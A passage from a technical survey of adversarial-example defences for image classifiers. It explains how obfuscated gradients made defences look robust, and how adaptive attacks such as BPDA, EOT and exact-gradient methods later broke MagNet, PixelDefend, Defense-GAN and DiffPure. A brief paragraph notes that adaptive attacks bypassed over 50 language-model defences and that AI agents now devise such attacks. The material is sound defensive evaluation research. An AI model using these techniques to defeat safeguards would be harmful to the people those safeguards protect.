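| Shattered | thermometer encoding; the image transformations of Guo and colleagues; the neighbour-distance detector | BPDA for the first, BPDA and EOT for the second; high-confidence adversarial examples for the detector |
| Stochastic | stochastic activation pruning; random resizing and padding | EOT |
| Vanishing or exploding | PixelDefend; Defense-GAN | BPDA |

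The group counts six of the seven as completely defeated, with accuracy of 9% or less under attack, and Defense-GAN as partially defeated. The attacks stayed within the threat model stated in each paper. The other two defences were both forms of adversarial training, and the group could not invalidate the claims made for either.

### Five warning signs

An evaluator can often detect obfuscated gradients without knowing how the defence works, because they produce results that a sound attack could not. Athalye and colleagues list five:

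1. **One-step attacks beat iterative ones.** An attack with many steps can do everything a single step can, so a worse result suggests that it has got stuck.
2. **Black-box attacks beat white-box ones.** A white-box attacker has strictly more information and should do at least as well.
3. **Unbounded attacks don't always succeed.** With no limit on the perturbation, an attacker can replace the whole image, so accuracy should fall to zero.
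4. **Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.** Trying 100,000 random points within the budget should not beat a directed search.
5. **A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.** Every perturbation allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one.

The group warns that these signs may not cover all cases of masking, and they help only if reviewers look for them. In 2024 IEEE S&P, a leading security conference, accepted a paper on Sabre, a preprocessing defence, although the paper's own results showed several of the signs. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, points out that Sabre did better against 100 steps of PGD than against a single step. On a set of speech recordings, its accuracy was 83.57% without an attack and 95.68% under 20-step PGD. The Sabre paper also reported about 93% accuracy at an l-infinity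 budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn any image uniform grey.

Sabre's designers released four versions of the code, and Carlini found a different fault in the gradients of each:

- In the original version, the evaluation applied BPDA with the identity to a step that was already differentiable, which replaced a good gradient with a worse one.
- The second version contained a supposedly smooth rounding function whose slope had the wrong sign almost everywhere.
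- The third rounded to eight levels. The gradient was exactly zero, and the defence appeared to have 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.
- In the fourth, PGD raised accuracy to 100%. Carlini reversed the direction of the steps and accuracy fell to 4%.

For each of the first three versions, changing one line of code reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to zero. Carlini removed the third version's rounding during the attack and restored it for the final test.

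### Adaptive attacks that were not adaptive enough

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences whose designers had tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-examined thirteen defences from three leading conferences and circumvented all of them. Most added no robustness, since the new attacks reduced their accuracy to that of an undefended baseline.

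Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break these defences. They attribute the failures to how designers tested their defences, often reusing an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. Many defences combine several components, but only one or two matter, and an attack aimed at those is easier to optimise.

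The study also found that some evaluations maximised a loss that was a poor measure of success, so even a perfect optimiser could have reached the highest loss without causing a misclassification. BPDA and EOT improve the attacker's gradients, but they don't reveal or fix a poorly chosen loss.

Weak attacks also harm adversarial training when designers combine it with another defence. If the attack used in training fails to find adversarial examples, the network never learns to resist them. Several such combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone.

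The list of broken defences has kept growing. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, a 2025 paper on testing language models, reports that adaptive attacks have bypassed over 50 defences from top conferences.

### Why RobustBench leaves these defences out

The three kinds of model that the RobustBench leaderboard excludes correspond to quantisation, randomisation and iterative projection. Croce and colleagues give a separate reason for each rule:

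- **Zero gradients** leave only attacks that work by querying the model, which are generally weaker. BPDA can help, but someone has to choose the approximation for each defence. The group also knew of no defence based solely on zero gradients that achieved competitive robustness.
- **Randomness** makes gradient estimates noisy for white-box and black-box attacks alike, and EOT does not always solve the problem. It also changes the meaning of robust accuracy, since the prediction for a given input can vary.
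- **Optimisation loops** make backpropagation very difficult or extremely expensive. Evaluators usually need hand-made losses for such defences.

A leaderboard needs one test that works for every entry. The RobustBench organisers argue on their website that adaptive evaluations "cannot be standardized by definition", so they restrict the models instead. They concede that these restrictions may bias the leaderboard and promise to relax them if reliable standard tests appear. The project's page on PyPI, the public repository of Python software, still lists all three rules.

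A defence's absence from the leaderboard is therefore not evidence that it is weak. Randomised smoothing, for example, breaks the leaderboard's rule on randomness even though it comes with a certificate of robustness. If an excluded defence has no proof, its robustness figure is only as reliable as the adaptive attack used to measure it.

### Evaluation practice since 2025

NIST (2025) states that evaluators need to test defences against strong adaptive attacks, but practice is uneven. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) find that many evaluations lack rigour and that robustness to small perturbations remains largely unsolved. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), by contrast, includes an appendix that checks for signs of obfuscated gradients, such as black-box attacks that outperform white-box ones.

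A recent re-evaluation shows how much a standard test can miss. "Ensemble everything everywhere" is a defence that makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, takes predictions from several layers of the network and combines them with a special voting rule. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, corrected in 2025, attacked it on 100 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, adding one measure at a time:

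| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, computed on a copy that averages the layers' predictions | 32.6% |
| With EOT added | 27.5% |
| With more draws, adjusted step counts and a different loss | 11.3% |

The largest drops came from removing the voting rule during the attack and from the final tuning. Using an approximation in both the forward and backward passes worked well here, unlike in the 2018 attacks on PixelDefend and thermometer encoding, so an evaluator has reason to try this as well as approximating only the backward pass.

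Two diagnostic tests could have exposed the problem earlier. Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an input and found a surface full of spikes, which became much smoother once they held the random numbers constant. They also ran a unit test, which retrains the model's last layer so that every test input is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then checks whether the attack finds it. The attack used in the original evaluation found it for only 60% of inputs.

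Attacks can contain errors too. The first version of the re-evaluation ran several attack stages and measured each stage's budget from the previous stage's output, which allowed perturbations ten times too large. The defence's designer found the bug. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the adversarial examples to disk and scoring them with a separate program that checks them against the original data.

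*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) tests the attacks themselves. Its benchmark, AttackBench, runs many attacks on the same models under the same limits and scores each by how close it comes, across all perturbation sizes, to the best result any of them achieved. The benchmark keeps the best perturbation found during a run, whereas many attack libraries return only the last one.

Randomised defences still have no agreed standard test. *Auto-ART* (2026) found that earlier tests of diffusion purifiers used too few random draws and relied on approximate gradients, and it calls for a protocol with at least 50 draws. Researchers in other fields now make the same underlying mistake too. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) describes how they use fixed attacks to test defences that alter gradients to stop attackers from reconstructing training data.

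Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, but AI agents can now do part of the work. In 2025, an ensemble of agents broke 37% of the real-world defences in *AutoAdvExBench*. In the more recent *Claudini*, agents devised attacks that outperformed existing methods against language models.

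## Projecting inputs onto a learned model of normal data

Projection defences are based on the off-manifold hypothesis about why adversarial examples exist. Normal images lie in a thin, curved region of pixel space called the data manifold, which has far fewer directions of variation than there are pixels. An MNIST image, for example, has 784 pixel values, but nearly every random setting of them looks like static rather than a digit. According to the hypothesis, an adversarial perturbation pushes an image off the manifold to a place where the classifier had no training data and its predictions are unreliable. Moving the image back should then restore the correct prediction.

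Designers state this task as an optimisation problem in one of two ways. One is the projection defined earlier, which picks the member m of a set M of normal images that is closest to the input x. The other replaces the set by a probability p and looks for the likeliest image within a fixed distance of the input:

maximise p(m) subject to ‖m − x‖ ≤ ε_defend.

Either way, the classifier receives the solution m instead of x. Nobody knows M or p for natural images, so these defences approximate them with a generative model trained on clean images. The search for m is usually approximate too.

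*PixelDefend* (Song et al., 2017) used PixelCNN, a network that assigns a probability to any image, to test whether adversarial examples are less probable than normal CIFAR-10 images. Adversarial examples from four standard attacks had systematically lower probabilities than clean test images, even though the attacks changed no colour value by more than 8/255 and PixelCNN had been trained without them. But random noise of the same size also lowered the probability, while reducing the classifier's accuracy only from 92% to 87%, so low probability alone does not make an image adversarial. The attacks also made no attempt to keep the images probable, so the test does not show whether they could have.

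### Rejecting or repairing with an autoencoder

*Two-Pronged Defense against Adversarial Examples* (Meng and Chen, 2017) introduced MagNet, which uses autoencoders trained only on clean images. Because an autoencoder has to squeeze each image through a restricted internal representation, it should copy normal images well and others badly. MagNet uses this in three steps:

1. **Reconstruction test.** A detector computes ‖x − AE(x)‖, the distance between the input and its reconstruction, and rejects the input if this exceeds a threshold. For MNIST, Meng and Chen set the threshold so that each detector rejects at most 0.1% of clean validation images.
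2. **Prediction test.** On CIFAR-10, further detectors compare the classifier's probabilities for x with those for AE(x) and reject the input if the two differ too much.
3. **Repair.** If no detector objects, a "reformer" passes AE(x) to the classifier.

The detectors are meant for inputs far from the manifold and the reformer for those close to it. On CIFAR-10, Meng and Chen found that some perturbations were too large for the reformer to repair but too small for the detectors to catch.

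Meng and Chen mainly tested MagNet against attackers who knew the classifier but not the autoencoders, and counted a rejected attack as a success for the defence. MagNet scored at least 92% against ten attacks on MNIST and at least 76% on CIFAR-10, where it reduced accuracy on clean images from 90.6% to 86.8%. They did not claim white-box security, and every attack succeeded when they gave the attacker the reformer's weights. They therefore proposed training many different autoencoders and picking one at random for each input, much as a cipher relies on a secret key. They reported 80% accuracy against a "grey-box" attacker, who knew everything about the defence except the autoencoders' weights.

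### Searching for a likelier image nearby

PixelDefend solves the second optimisation problem, with PixelCNN supplying the probability. PixelCNN treats an image as a sequence of values, read row by row, and multiplies together the probability of each value given all the earlier ones:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Purification follows the same order:

1. Take the next colour value v and list the levels within ε_defend of it. For CIFAR-10, Song and colleagues allowed 16 levels up or down.
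2. Use PixelCNN to compute the probability of each of these levels, given the values already purified.
3. Replace v by the likeliest level in the list and go on to the next value.

A CIFAR-10 image requires 3,072 such choices. The method is greedy, so it can miss the most likely image. Suppose the first value can be 100, with probability 0.6, or 110, with probability 0.4. If the best choice for the second value has probability 0.5 after 100 but 0.9 after 110, the greedy method picks 100 and ends with 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, although starting with 110 would have given 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Song and colleagues also tried a standard gradient-based optimiser, which did worse and, from most starting points, lowered the image's probability.

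A small ε_defend leaves some of the perturbation in place, while a very large one would turn every input into the same most probable image. With ε_defend set to 16 levels, PixelDefend reduced the clean accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier from 92% to 85%. Under the most damaging of five attacks at 8/255, it raised accuracy from zero to 46%. Combining PixelDefend with a classifier trained on single-step adversarial examples raised this to about 70%.

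The attacks in these tests targeted the classifier alone. Song and colleagues gave several reasons to expect that an attack on the whole system would be hard. When they tried to differentiate through the purification, the gradients vanished, and ten hours of computation on 100 images produced no successful attack, but this shows only that this particular search failed. They also argued that, since PixelCNN and the classifier are trained separately, a change that makes an image more probable has little to do with one that makes the classifier err. Even if this is generally true, an attacker needs only one perturbation that survives purification and fools the classifier.

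### Searching the output of an image generator

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, return to the first problem, with a set M that consists of everything an image generator can produce. The generator G comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to turn short lists of random numbers into images while another learns to tell those images from real ones. A list z of such numbers is a latent code, and G(z) is the image it produces. To classify x, Defense-GAN does the following:

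1. Draw R latent codes at random.
2. From each, take L steps of gradient descent on ‖G(z) − x‖², changing z so that the generated image comes to resemble x.
3. Choose the code z* with the smallest remaining distance and classify G(z*).

The main experiments ran L = 200 gradient steps from each of R = 10 starting points, or 2,000 steps per image. The restarts matter because the search often gets stuck at a poor match. With 100 steps per start, one MNIST classifier's accuracy on clean images was 70% with one start, 98% with ten and 99.7% with twenty.

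In principle, a perfect generator can reproduce any normal image, so clean inputs should pass through unchanged, while a perturbation unlike anything in the training data should disappear. Samangouei and colleagues reported accuracies of 92% to 99% on MNIST, depending on the classifier, under a strong white-box attack. They presented the difficulty of differentiating through the search as an advantage.

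Their results already showed one of the warning signs of obfuscated gradients, because black-box attacks succeeded more often than white-box ones. A single-step attack with ε = 0.3 left one classifier with 98.8% accuracy when the gradients came from the defended system, but only 91% to 93% when they came from a substitute network. The same happened with all four classifiers they tested.

### Following the score, and projecting activations

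Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, use an energy-based model, which assigns each image a number E(x), low for normal images, and defines

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z.

The constant Z is the sum of exp(−E) over all possible images, which is infeasible to compute, but the gradient ∇ log p(x) = −∇E(x) does not depend on it. This gradient, called the score (unrelated to class scores), points towards more probable images. Earlier energy-based purifiers followed it in noisy steps, typically more than 1,000 per image. Yoon and colleagues estimate the score by training a network s to remove noise. They add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to a clean image x and train s so that the noisy image x̃ satisfies x̃ + σ²·s(x̃) ≈ x.

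At test time the purifier adds fresh noise to the input and then takes a few deterministic steps:

x₀ = x + noise, xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + αₜ₋₁ · s(xₜ₋₁),

where α is the step size. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, eight times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. It is supposed to drown out the perturbation and make the input look like the noisy images on which s was trained. The system averages the classifier's predictions over several runs. By the designers' own account, the version without added noise was vulnerable to a strong attack that estimated gradients through the full purification. Diffusion purifiers develop the same combination of noise and denoising.

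*PurSAMERE* (2026) points out that climbing towards higher probability stops wherever the estimated score is zero, which may be a saddle point of the probability or a place where the network's estimate is wrong. *PurSAMERE* instead looks nearby for an image with a low expected reconstruction error.

Projection can also be applied to a network's activations. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Close-loop Control* (2021) adapts a method from control engineering, where a controller usually compares a system's state with a reference path and corrects the difference. A network classifying an unknown image has no reference path, so the method instead moves each layer's activations towards a manifold of normal activations, learned with principal component analysis or a small autoencoder.

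*Self-Healing Robust Neural Networks via Closed-Loop Control* (2022) analyses the linear case. If normal activations lie in a flat subspace, the best correction leaves the part of a perturbation inside the subspace unchanged and multiplies the part outside it by c/(1 + c), where c is the penalty on large corrections. With c = 0.1, about 9% of the outside part remains.

### Claims against re-measurements

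Later attacks greatly reduced the accuracy of all these defences:

| Defence | Test | Earlier figure | Under a stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, l2 of about 4 | 92–99% | 55% |
| Energy-based purification | CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 69.71% | 33.7% |
| Activation projection | CIFAR-10, l-infinity 2/255 | 34.5% | 5.6% |

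The Defense-GAN figures are not strictly comparable, since the original test set no fixed limit on the perturbation.

Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to obtain the lower figures for PixelDefend and Defense-GAN. They also found that putting PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier made it no more robust, which casts doubt on the 70% that Song and colleagues obtained by combining the two.

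Croce and colleagues attacked energy-based purification without BPDA, averaging the purifier's exact gradient over 200 draws of the noise. An attacker can compute this gradient because the purifier takes so few steps, but Yoon and colleagues had approximated it in their strongest test. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) also uses exact gradients against this defence because of the small number of steps. The remaining 33.7% accuracy is a real gain over the unprotected classifier, which scored zero, but each prediction takes 176 times as long, and adversarially trained networks do better at normal speed.

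The 34.5% for activation projection comes from Croce and colleagues' reconstruction of the defence, tested with perturbations computed against the network without it. The original paper had reported 50% accuracy at this small budget and 11% at 8/255. It argued that an adaptive attack would be infeasible because it would have to steer the corrections towards zero. Croce and colleagues pointed out that the network can misclassify an input even when the corrections are not zero. They treated the corrections as constants when computing the gradient, which lowered accuracy to 9.5%, and a stronger version of PGD lowered it to 5.6%.

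MagNet failed even against the kind of attacker Meng and Chen designed it to stop. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017), Carlini and Wagner trained 32 autoencoders and searched for perturbations that got past all of them. They then tested these perturbations on a defender with 16 different autoencoders. The attack produced the wrong class they had chosen for 99% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images. The average l2 perturbation was only moderately larger than for an undefended classifier: 2.25 instead of 1.64 on MNIST, and 0.45 instead of 0.30 on CIFAR-10. The comparison with a cipher fails because knowing other keys doesn't help to decrypt a message, whereas autoencoders trained for the same task make similar mistakes, so attackers can develop the attack on their own autoencoders.

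### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Better attacks broke these defences, but projection would still be vulnerable even if it could be computed exactly. Schott and colleagues give two reasons. First, many adversarial examples still look like normal data to people, so they may lie on or very near the manifold. Second, the classifier that receives the projected input is as vulnerable as before, so the attacker only has to find an input whose projection is misclassified.

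The two-feature classifier used earlier shows when projection helps and when it doesn't. Its score is s = 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.6, with class A for positive scores. PGD changed its prediction by moving the input (0.60, 0.50) to (0.55, 0.55). Suppose normal data lie on a straight line through the original input:

- **The line x₂ = x₁ − 0.10.** The perturbation is at right angles to this line, so projection undoes it completely. With a budget of 0.05 per feature, an attacker can shift the projected point only as far as (0.55, 0.45), where the score is 0.15 and the prediction is still A. Here the defence works.
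- **The line x₁ + x₂ = 1.10.** The perturbed input is on this line too. Projection leaves it exactly where it is, its score is −0.05, and the classifier predicts B.

The defence fails if the classifier makes mistakes close to x *along* the manifold, which can happen even though the training data lie there. Athalye and colleagues tested Defense-GAN by using reparameterisation to search the generator's outputs directly. For every MNIST image they attacked, they found a generated image close to the original that the classifier got wrong. The average l2 distance was about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for an undefended classifier. Restricting the attacker to the generator's manifold therefore made the average perturbation about 1.46 times as large but did not prevent any of the attacks.

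This result shows that the defence fails, but it is weaker evidence against the hypothesis. A generator only approximates the set of images that people would call digits, so some of the adversarial examples may be images that it can produce but that people would not call digits. A better generator might exclude those. *Generative Models for Security* (2021) notes that attackers with their own generative model can produce an adversarial example from scratch instead of perturbing an existing image, which may leave no perturbation for a projection to remove.

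Projection can even make a perturbation larger. Suppose the clean image x is in M and the attacker moves it by ε. The nearest member of M to the attacked image is at most ε away, because x itself is that close, but it may lie on the far side of the attacked image from x. The projected image can then be up to 2ε from x. For example, suppose M contains only two images, both uniformly grey, with brightness 0.40 and 0.58. If the attacker changes the brightness from 0.40 to 0.50, the nearest member is now 0.58, so projection increases the perturbation from 0.10 to 0.18. This can happen when M is curved or has gaps, but not when it is flat, like the lines above.

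Carlini and Wagner observed this effect in APE-GAN, a defence whose generator is meant to clean an adversarial example in a single pass. They used an existing method to attack the classifier and generator together, and succeeded every time. On average, the adversarial examples were 4.3 away from the originals, and the generator's outputs were 5.8 away. The generator also darkened faint lines that the attack had drawn.

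Meng and Chen conceded in 2017 that a classifier with a projection in front of it is still a classifier, so it has adversarial examples of its own unless it agrees with human judgement nearly everywhere.

### Why a worse search protected Defense-GAN better

If Defense-GAN found the nearest generated image exactly, its accuracy under attack would be zero, because adversarial examples produced by the generator would pass through unchanged. In practice, its search is approximate and shifts the attacker's images slightly, so it kept 55% accuracy.

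This shift hardly matters for a clean digit, since the neighbouring images are normally classified the same way. The attacker has moved an adversarial example just far enough to cross the classifier's boundary, so a small shift can move it back. Even with BPDA, Athalye and colleagues succeeded on only 45% of images, with l2 distances of up to about 4.

Samangouei and colleagues had seen a milder form of this in their own tests. They varied the number of gradient steps L and measured accuracy on MNIST, both on clean images and under a black-box single-step attack:

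| Steps L | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92.7% | 79.6% |
| 100 | 97.3% | 89.5% |
| 400 | 98.7% | 93.3% |
| 1,600 | 99.6% | 90.8% |

Up to 400 search steps, a better match improves both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Beyond that, clean accuracy continues to rise, but accuracy under attack falls because the search begins to reproduce the perturbation along with the digit.

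Improving the generator's training or the search would thus bring the system closer to the ideal projection, which offers no protection. The 55% is only an upper bound, and a stronger attack could lower it. Ilyas and colleagues developed nearly the same defence at the same time, found the same weakness, and added adversarial training in response.

### Classifying without a separate classifier

Schott and colleagues went further, concluding that if the classifier behind the projection is the vulnerable part, the generative model should do the classifying itself. Their digit-by-digit model, mentioned earlier, is based on this reasoning. They call it analysis by synthesis (ABS).

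Each digit's model is a variational autoencoder, a kind of autoencoder whose codes follow a normal distribution. Its decoder G_y turns a code z into an image of digit y. For an input x, ABS computes for every class

ℓ_y(x) = max over z of [ −‖G_y(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − K(z) ],

where K(z) is a penalty for unusual codes and σ is a constant. Up to another constant, this is an estimate of the log-probability of x among images of class y. ABS predicts the class with the highest value. To find the maximum, it tries 8,000 random codes for each class and improves the best one with 50 gradient steps. An autoencoder's encoder would supply a code much faster, but it is a neural network and so open to attack itself. Schott and colleagues use it only in training.

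The formula makes a proof of robustness possible, because distances change gradually. Let r be the distance from x to its reconstruction under the true class, and d the distance to the nearest image that any other class's decoder can produce. An l2 perturbation of size ε can raise r to at most r + ε and lower d to at least d − ε. Leaving the penalty K aside, the true class stays ahead as long as r + ε < d − ε, which means

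ε < (d − r) / 2.

For r = 2 and d = 5, no perturbation smaller than 1.5 can change the prediction. The full bound, which includes the penalty term, averages 0.690 over the MNIST test set, compared with 0.48 for an earlier method with guarantees. It is not quite a certificate, because it assumes that the search has found the true minimum distance for each of the other classes. Schott and colleagues argue that the search nearly always finds this minimum, because the codes have few dimensions.

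They then attacked the model with more than a dozen methods and counted an image as broken if any of them succeeded. One attack, designed for ABS, moves the input step by step towards the best reconstruction from a wrong class. In a variant, Binary ABS, the system first rounds every pixel to black or white:

| MNIST accuracy | Ordinary network | Ordinary network with rounding | Adversarially trained | ABS | Binary ABS |
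|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.1% | 98.5% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| l2 of 1.5 | 8% | 3% | 35% | 80% | 39% |
| l-infinity of 0.3 | 0% | 64% | 88% | 8% | 77% |
| l0 of 12 pixels | 19% | 38% | 0% | 78% | 82% |

Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network resists attacks well only in the norm used to train it. ABS resists l2 and l0 attacks far better but fails at an l-infinity budget of 0.3. That budget lets an attacker change every pixel by up to 0.3, for an l2 distance of as much as 0.3 × √784 = 8.4, well beyond what ABS can withstand. Binary ABS does better at this budget largely because it rounds its inputs, which gives even an ordinary network 64% accuracy.

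The adversarial examples for ABS also look different, in that most appear to people to be halfway between two digits. The model therefore tends to fail on images that have become ambiguous. Schott and colleagues tried to turn random noise into images that ABS would confidently classify as digits, but it gave no confident prediction for any unrecognisable image. The ordinary and adversarially trained networks both confidently classified such images as digits.

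Like Defense-GAN, ABS runs a search on every input, so standard gradient attacks don't apply to it directly. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that this may have given it an unfair advantage. The lower bound makes the l2 result more believable than most, but it averages 0.690, well below the perturbation size of 1.5 at which they measured 80% accuracy.

ABS did not scale. It needs a generative model and a search for every class, so ImageNet would require 1,000 of each. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, it classified only 54% of clean images correctly, compared with about 95% for ordinary networks. The bound, (d − r)/2, depends on close reconstructions. A small model can reconstruct handwritten digits closely because they vary in few ways, but a blurred reconstruction of a photograph makes r large, which leaves little or nothing of the bound.

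## Purifying inputs with diffusion models

Diffusion models, which are networks trained to remove noise from images, can reproduce photographs far more closely than the small models in ABS. They generate a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. To purify an existing picture, they add some noise to it and then remove noise in the same way. Nie, Guo and colleagues introduced the best-known purifier of this kind, DiffPure, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022).

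### Adding noise and removing it

DiffPure handles an image in three steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise up to a chosen level t.
2. Run the diffusion model from t back to 0, removing the noise in many small steps.
3. Classify the result with an ordinary classifier.

The noise in step 1 follows the model's forward process, which repeatedly shrinks the image slightly and adds a little noise:

xₛ = √(1 − βₛ) · xₛ₋₁ + √βₛ · zₛ.

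Here zₛ is standard Gaussian noise, and a fixed schedule β₁, β₂, … sets how much of it each step adds. Sums of Gaussian noise are Gaussian too, so the purifier can jump straight to level t:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · z, where ᾱₜ = (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)…(1 − βₜ).

In the reverse process, a network n estimates the noise in the current image. Each step subtracts part of that estimate, rescales the image and adds a little fresh noise:

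xₛ₋₁ = [xₛ − βₛ · n(xₛ, s) / √(1 − ᾱₛ)] / √(1 − βₛ) + σₛ · z′ₛ.

DiffPure uses a continuous-time version of these equations. It draws random numbers both when adding noise and when removing it, so two runs on the same image give slightly different results.

The defender's main choice is t. In a common schedule, β rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps and pixel values run from −1 to 1. On that scale, a perturbation of 8/255 has a size of 0.063 per pixel:

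| Level t | Image multiplied by | Noise (standard deviation) | Perturbation remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.04 | 0.063 |
| 100 | 0.947 | 0.32 | 0.059 |
| 400 | 0.442 | 0.90 | 0.028 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 1.00 | 0.0004 |

At level 10, the perturbation is still larger than the typical noise, and the denoiser is likely to restore it along with the rest of the image. At level 1,000, almost nothing of the original remains, so the denoiser generates an unrelated picture. Practical settings lie between these extremes. For example, Wang and colleagues ran DiffPure at level 150 on ImageNet.

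Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images become more alike as the noise increases. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) points out that this theorem does not guarantee that the purified image keeps its original class. Enough noise makes an attacked image of a cat indistinguishable from clean images of both cats and dogs.

The noise also hides less of the perturbation than it appears to from the table. At level 100 it is about five times as large as the perturbation at each pixel, but the perturbation is a fixed pattern across all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. The pattern's length is about 0.059 × √3,072 = 3.3, while the noise along any one direction is typically 0.32. Much of the pattern therefore remains after the first step, so purification works only if the denoiser removes it.

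### The dispute over DiffPure's robustness

Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% accuracy for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity budget of 8/255, and 89.02% on clean images. They attacked it with AutoAttack, which needed gradients through the whole purifier. Backpropagation normally keeps the intermediate results of every step in memory, and DiffPure runs a large network about 100 times per image. To save memory, they used the adjoint method, which approximates the gradient by solving a second differential equation.

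In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), Lee and Kim showed that evaluations with the adjoint method had overstated DiffPure's robustness. They computed gradients through a surrogate purifier, which fits in memory because it takes fewer, longer denoising steps, and used those gradients to attack the full purifier. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026), Du, Hill and Cai re-ran this attack and measured 50.59% accuracy.

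The surrogate is still an approximation. Gradient checkpointing gives the exact gradient by doing part of the computation twice:

1. Run the purifier once, saving only the image and the random noise at each step.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the purified image.
3. Load the image and noise saved for the last denoising step, repeat that step alone, and multiply the gradient by the step's derivatives.
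4. Discard the intermediate results and do the same for the step before, until the gradient reaches the input.

If one denoising step computes xₛ₋₁ = D(xₛ, zₛ), the rule in step 3 is

∂L/∂xₛ = (∂D/∂xₛ)ᵀ · ∂L/∂xₛ₋₁.

The graphics processor only has to hold the computation for one step at a time. On a different purifier with up to 1,500 steps, Du and colleagues found that ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory beyond 150 steps, while checkpointing used a constant amount and took about twice as long. Their attack, MEFA, combines checkpointing with EOT, averaging the gradient over 20 random purifications. It lowered DiffPure's accuracy to about 42%:

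| Attack on DiffPure (CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack with adjoint gradients, 2022 | 89.02% | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim's surrogate, re-run by Du and colleagues | 87.06% | 50.59% |
| DiffAttack, 2023, as first reported | 87.50% | 46.88% |
| DiffAttack, re-scored by Du and colleagues | 93.33% | 61.57% |
| MEFA with self-tuning PGD, 2026 | 93.33% | 42.75% |
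| MEFA with ordinary PGD, 2026 | 93.33% | 41.76% |

The last two figures differ by only five of the 510 test images. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar figure, 42.20%, for DiffPure with a larger classifier, under 200 steps of PGD with 20 draws per step, also using exact gradients. DiffPure has roughly the same robust accuracy as Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network from 2017, which AutoAttack reduced to 44.04%, but DiffPure's clean accuracy is about six points higher.

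BPDA, which broke many earlier defences, hardly works against diffusion purifiers. In Du and colleagues' test, it left DiffPure with 86.08% accuracy when it used the identity function as its approximation and 20 draws per step. Wang and colleagues explain that the identity is a fair substitute for JPEG compression and simple blurring, which return something close to their input. A diffusion purifier makes large, structured changes even to clean images, so the identity gives the attacker poor directions.

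On ImageNet at 4/255, MEFA lowered the accuracy of one DiffPure system from the reported 40.93% to 22%, though on only 100 images. It had a still larger effect on the energy-based purifier of *Stochastic Security*, which takes 1,500 noisy steps per image. Each step uses a gradient, so an attacker needs second derivatives, which are zero with the purifier's original activation functions. Du and colleagues trained a version with smooth activations, whose accuracy was 49.8% under BPDA and 6.08% with exact gradients. The original version's accuracy is still 53.5%, but its exact gradients are no more informative than BPDA's, so this figure is little evidence of its robustness.

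### One purification or many

Du and colleagues re-scored DiffAttack's accuracy of 46.88% as 61.57% because they defined a successful attack differently. DiffAttack counted an image as broken if even one random purification of it led to an error.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu took up this problem in *DiffBreak* (2025). They argued that a test with a single purification is unsound because an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly until one run fails. They proposed that the defender purify several copies and take a majority vote. Suppose an attacked image is misclassified in 40% of runs, always as the same wrong class:

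- A system that purifies once gets it right 60% of the time.
- An attacker who can submit it nine times to that system succeeds at least once with 99% probability.
- A system that takes a majority vote over nine copies gets it right 73% of the time.

If the error rate per run is 60% instead, the vote is right only 27% of the time, so voting helps on images that a single run usually classifies correctly and hurts on the others. The best attack in *DiffBreak* limits a measure of perceptual difference instead of the l-infinity distance, so its success rates don't belong in the table above.

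Du and colleagues average the class scores over 50 purifications instead of voting, with a similar effect. For DiffPure, going from one purification to 50 raised clean accuracy from 89.00% to 93.33% and lowered accuracy under attack from 45.69% to 42.75%. Averaging also made the measurements steadier. In three trials on the same 60 images, accuracy ranged from 48% to 58% with one purification and from 55% to 58% with 50.

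They also score saved adversarial images separately, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, so nobody has to repeat the attack to try another number of purifications. The attack takes about 18 minutes per image, and a full test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 took nine days. These long running times explain why most evaluations in this field use about 500 images or fewer.

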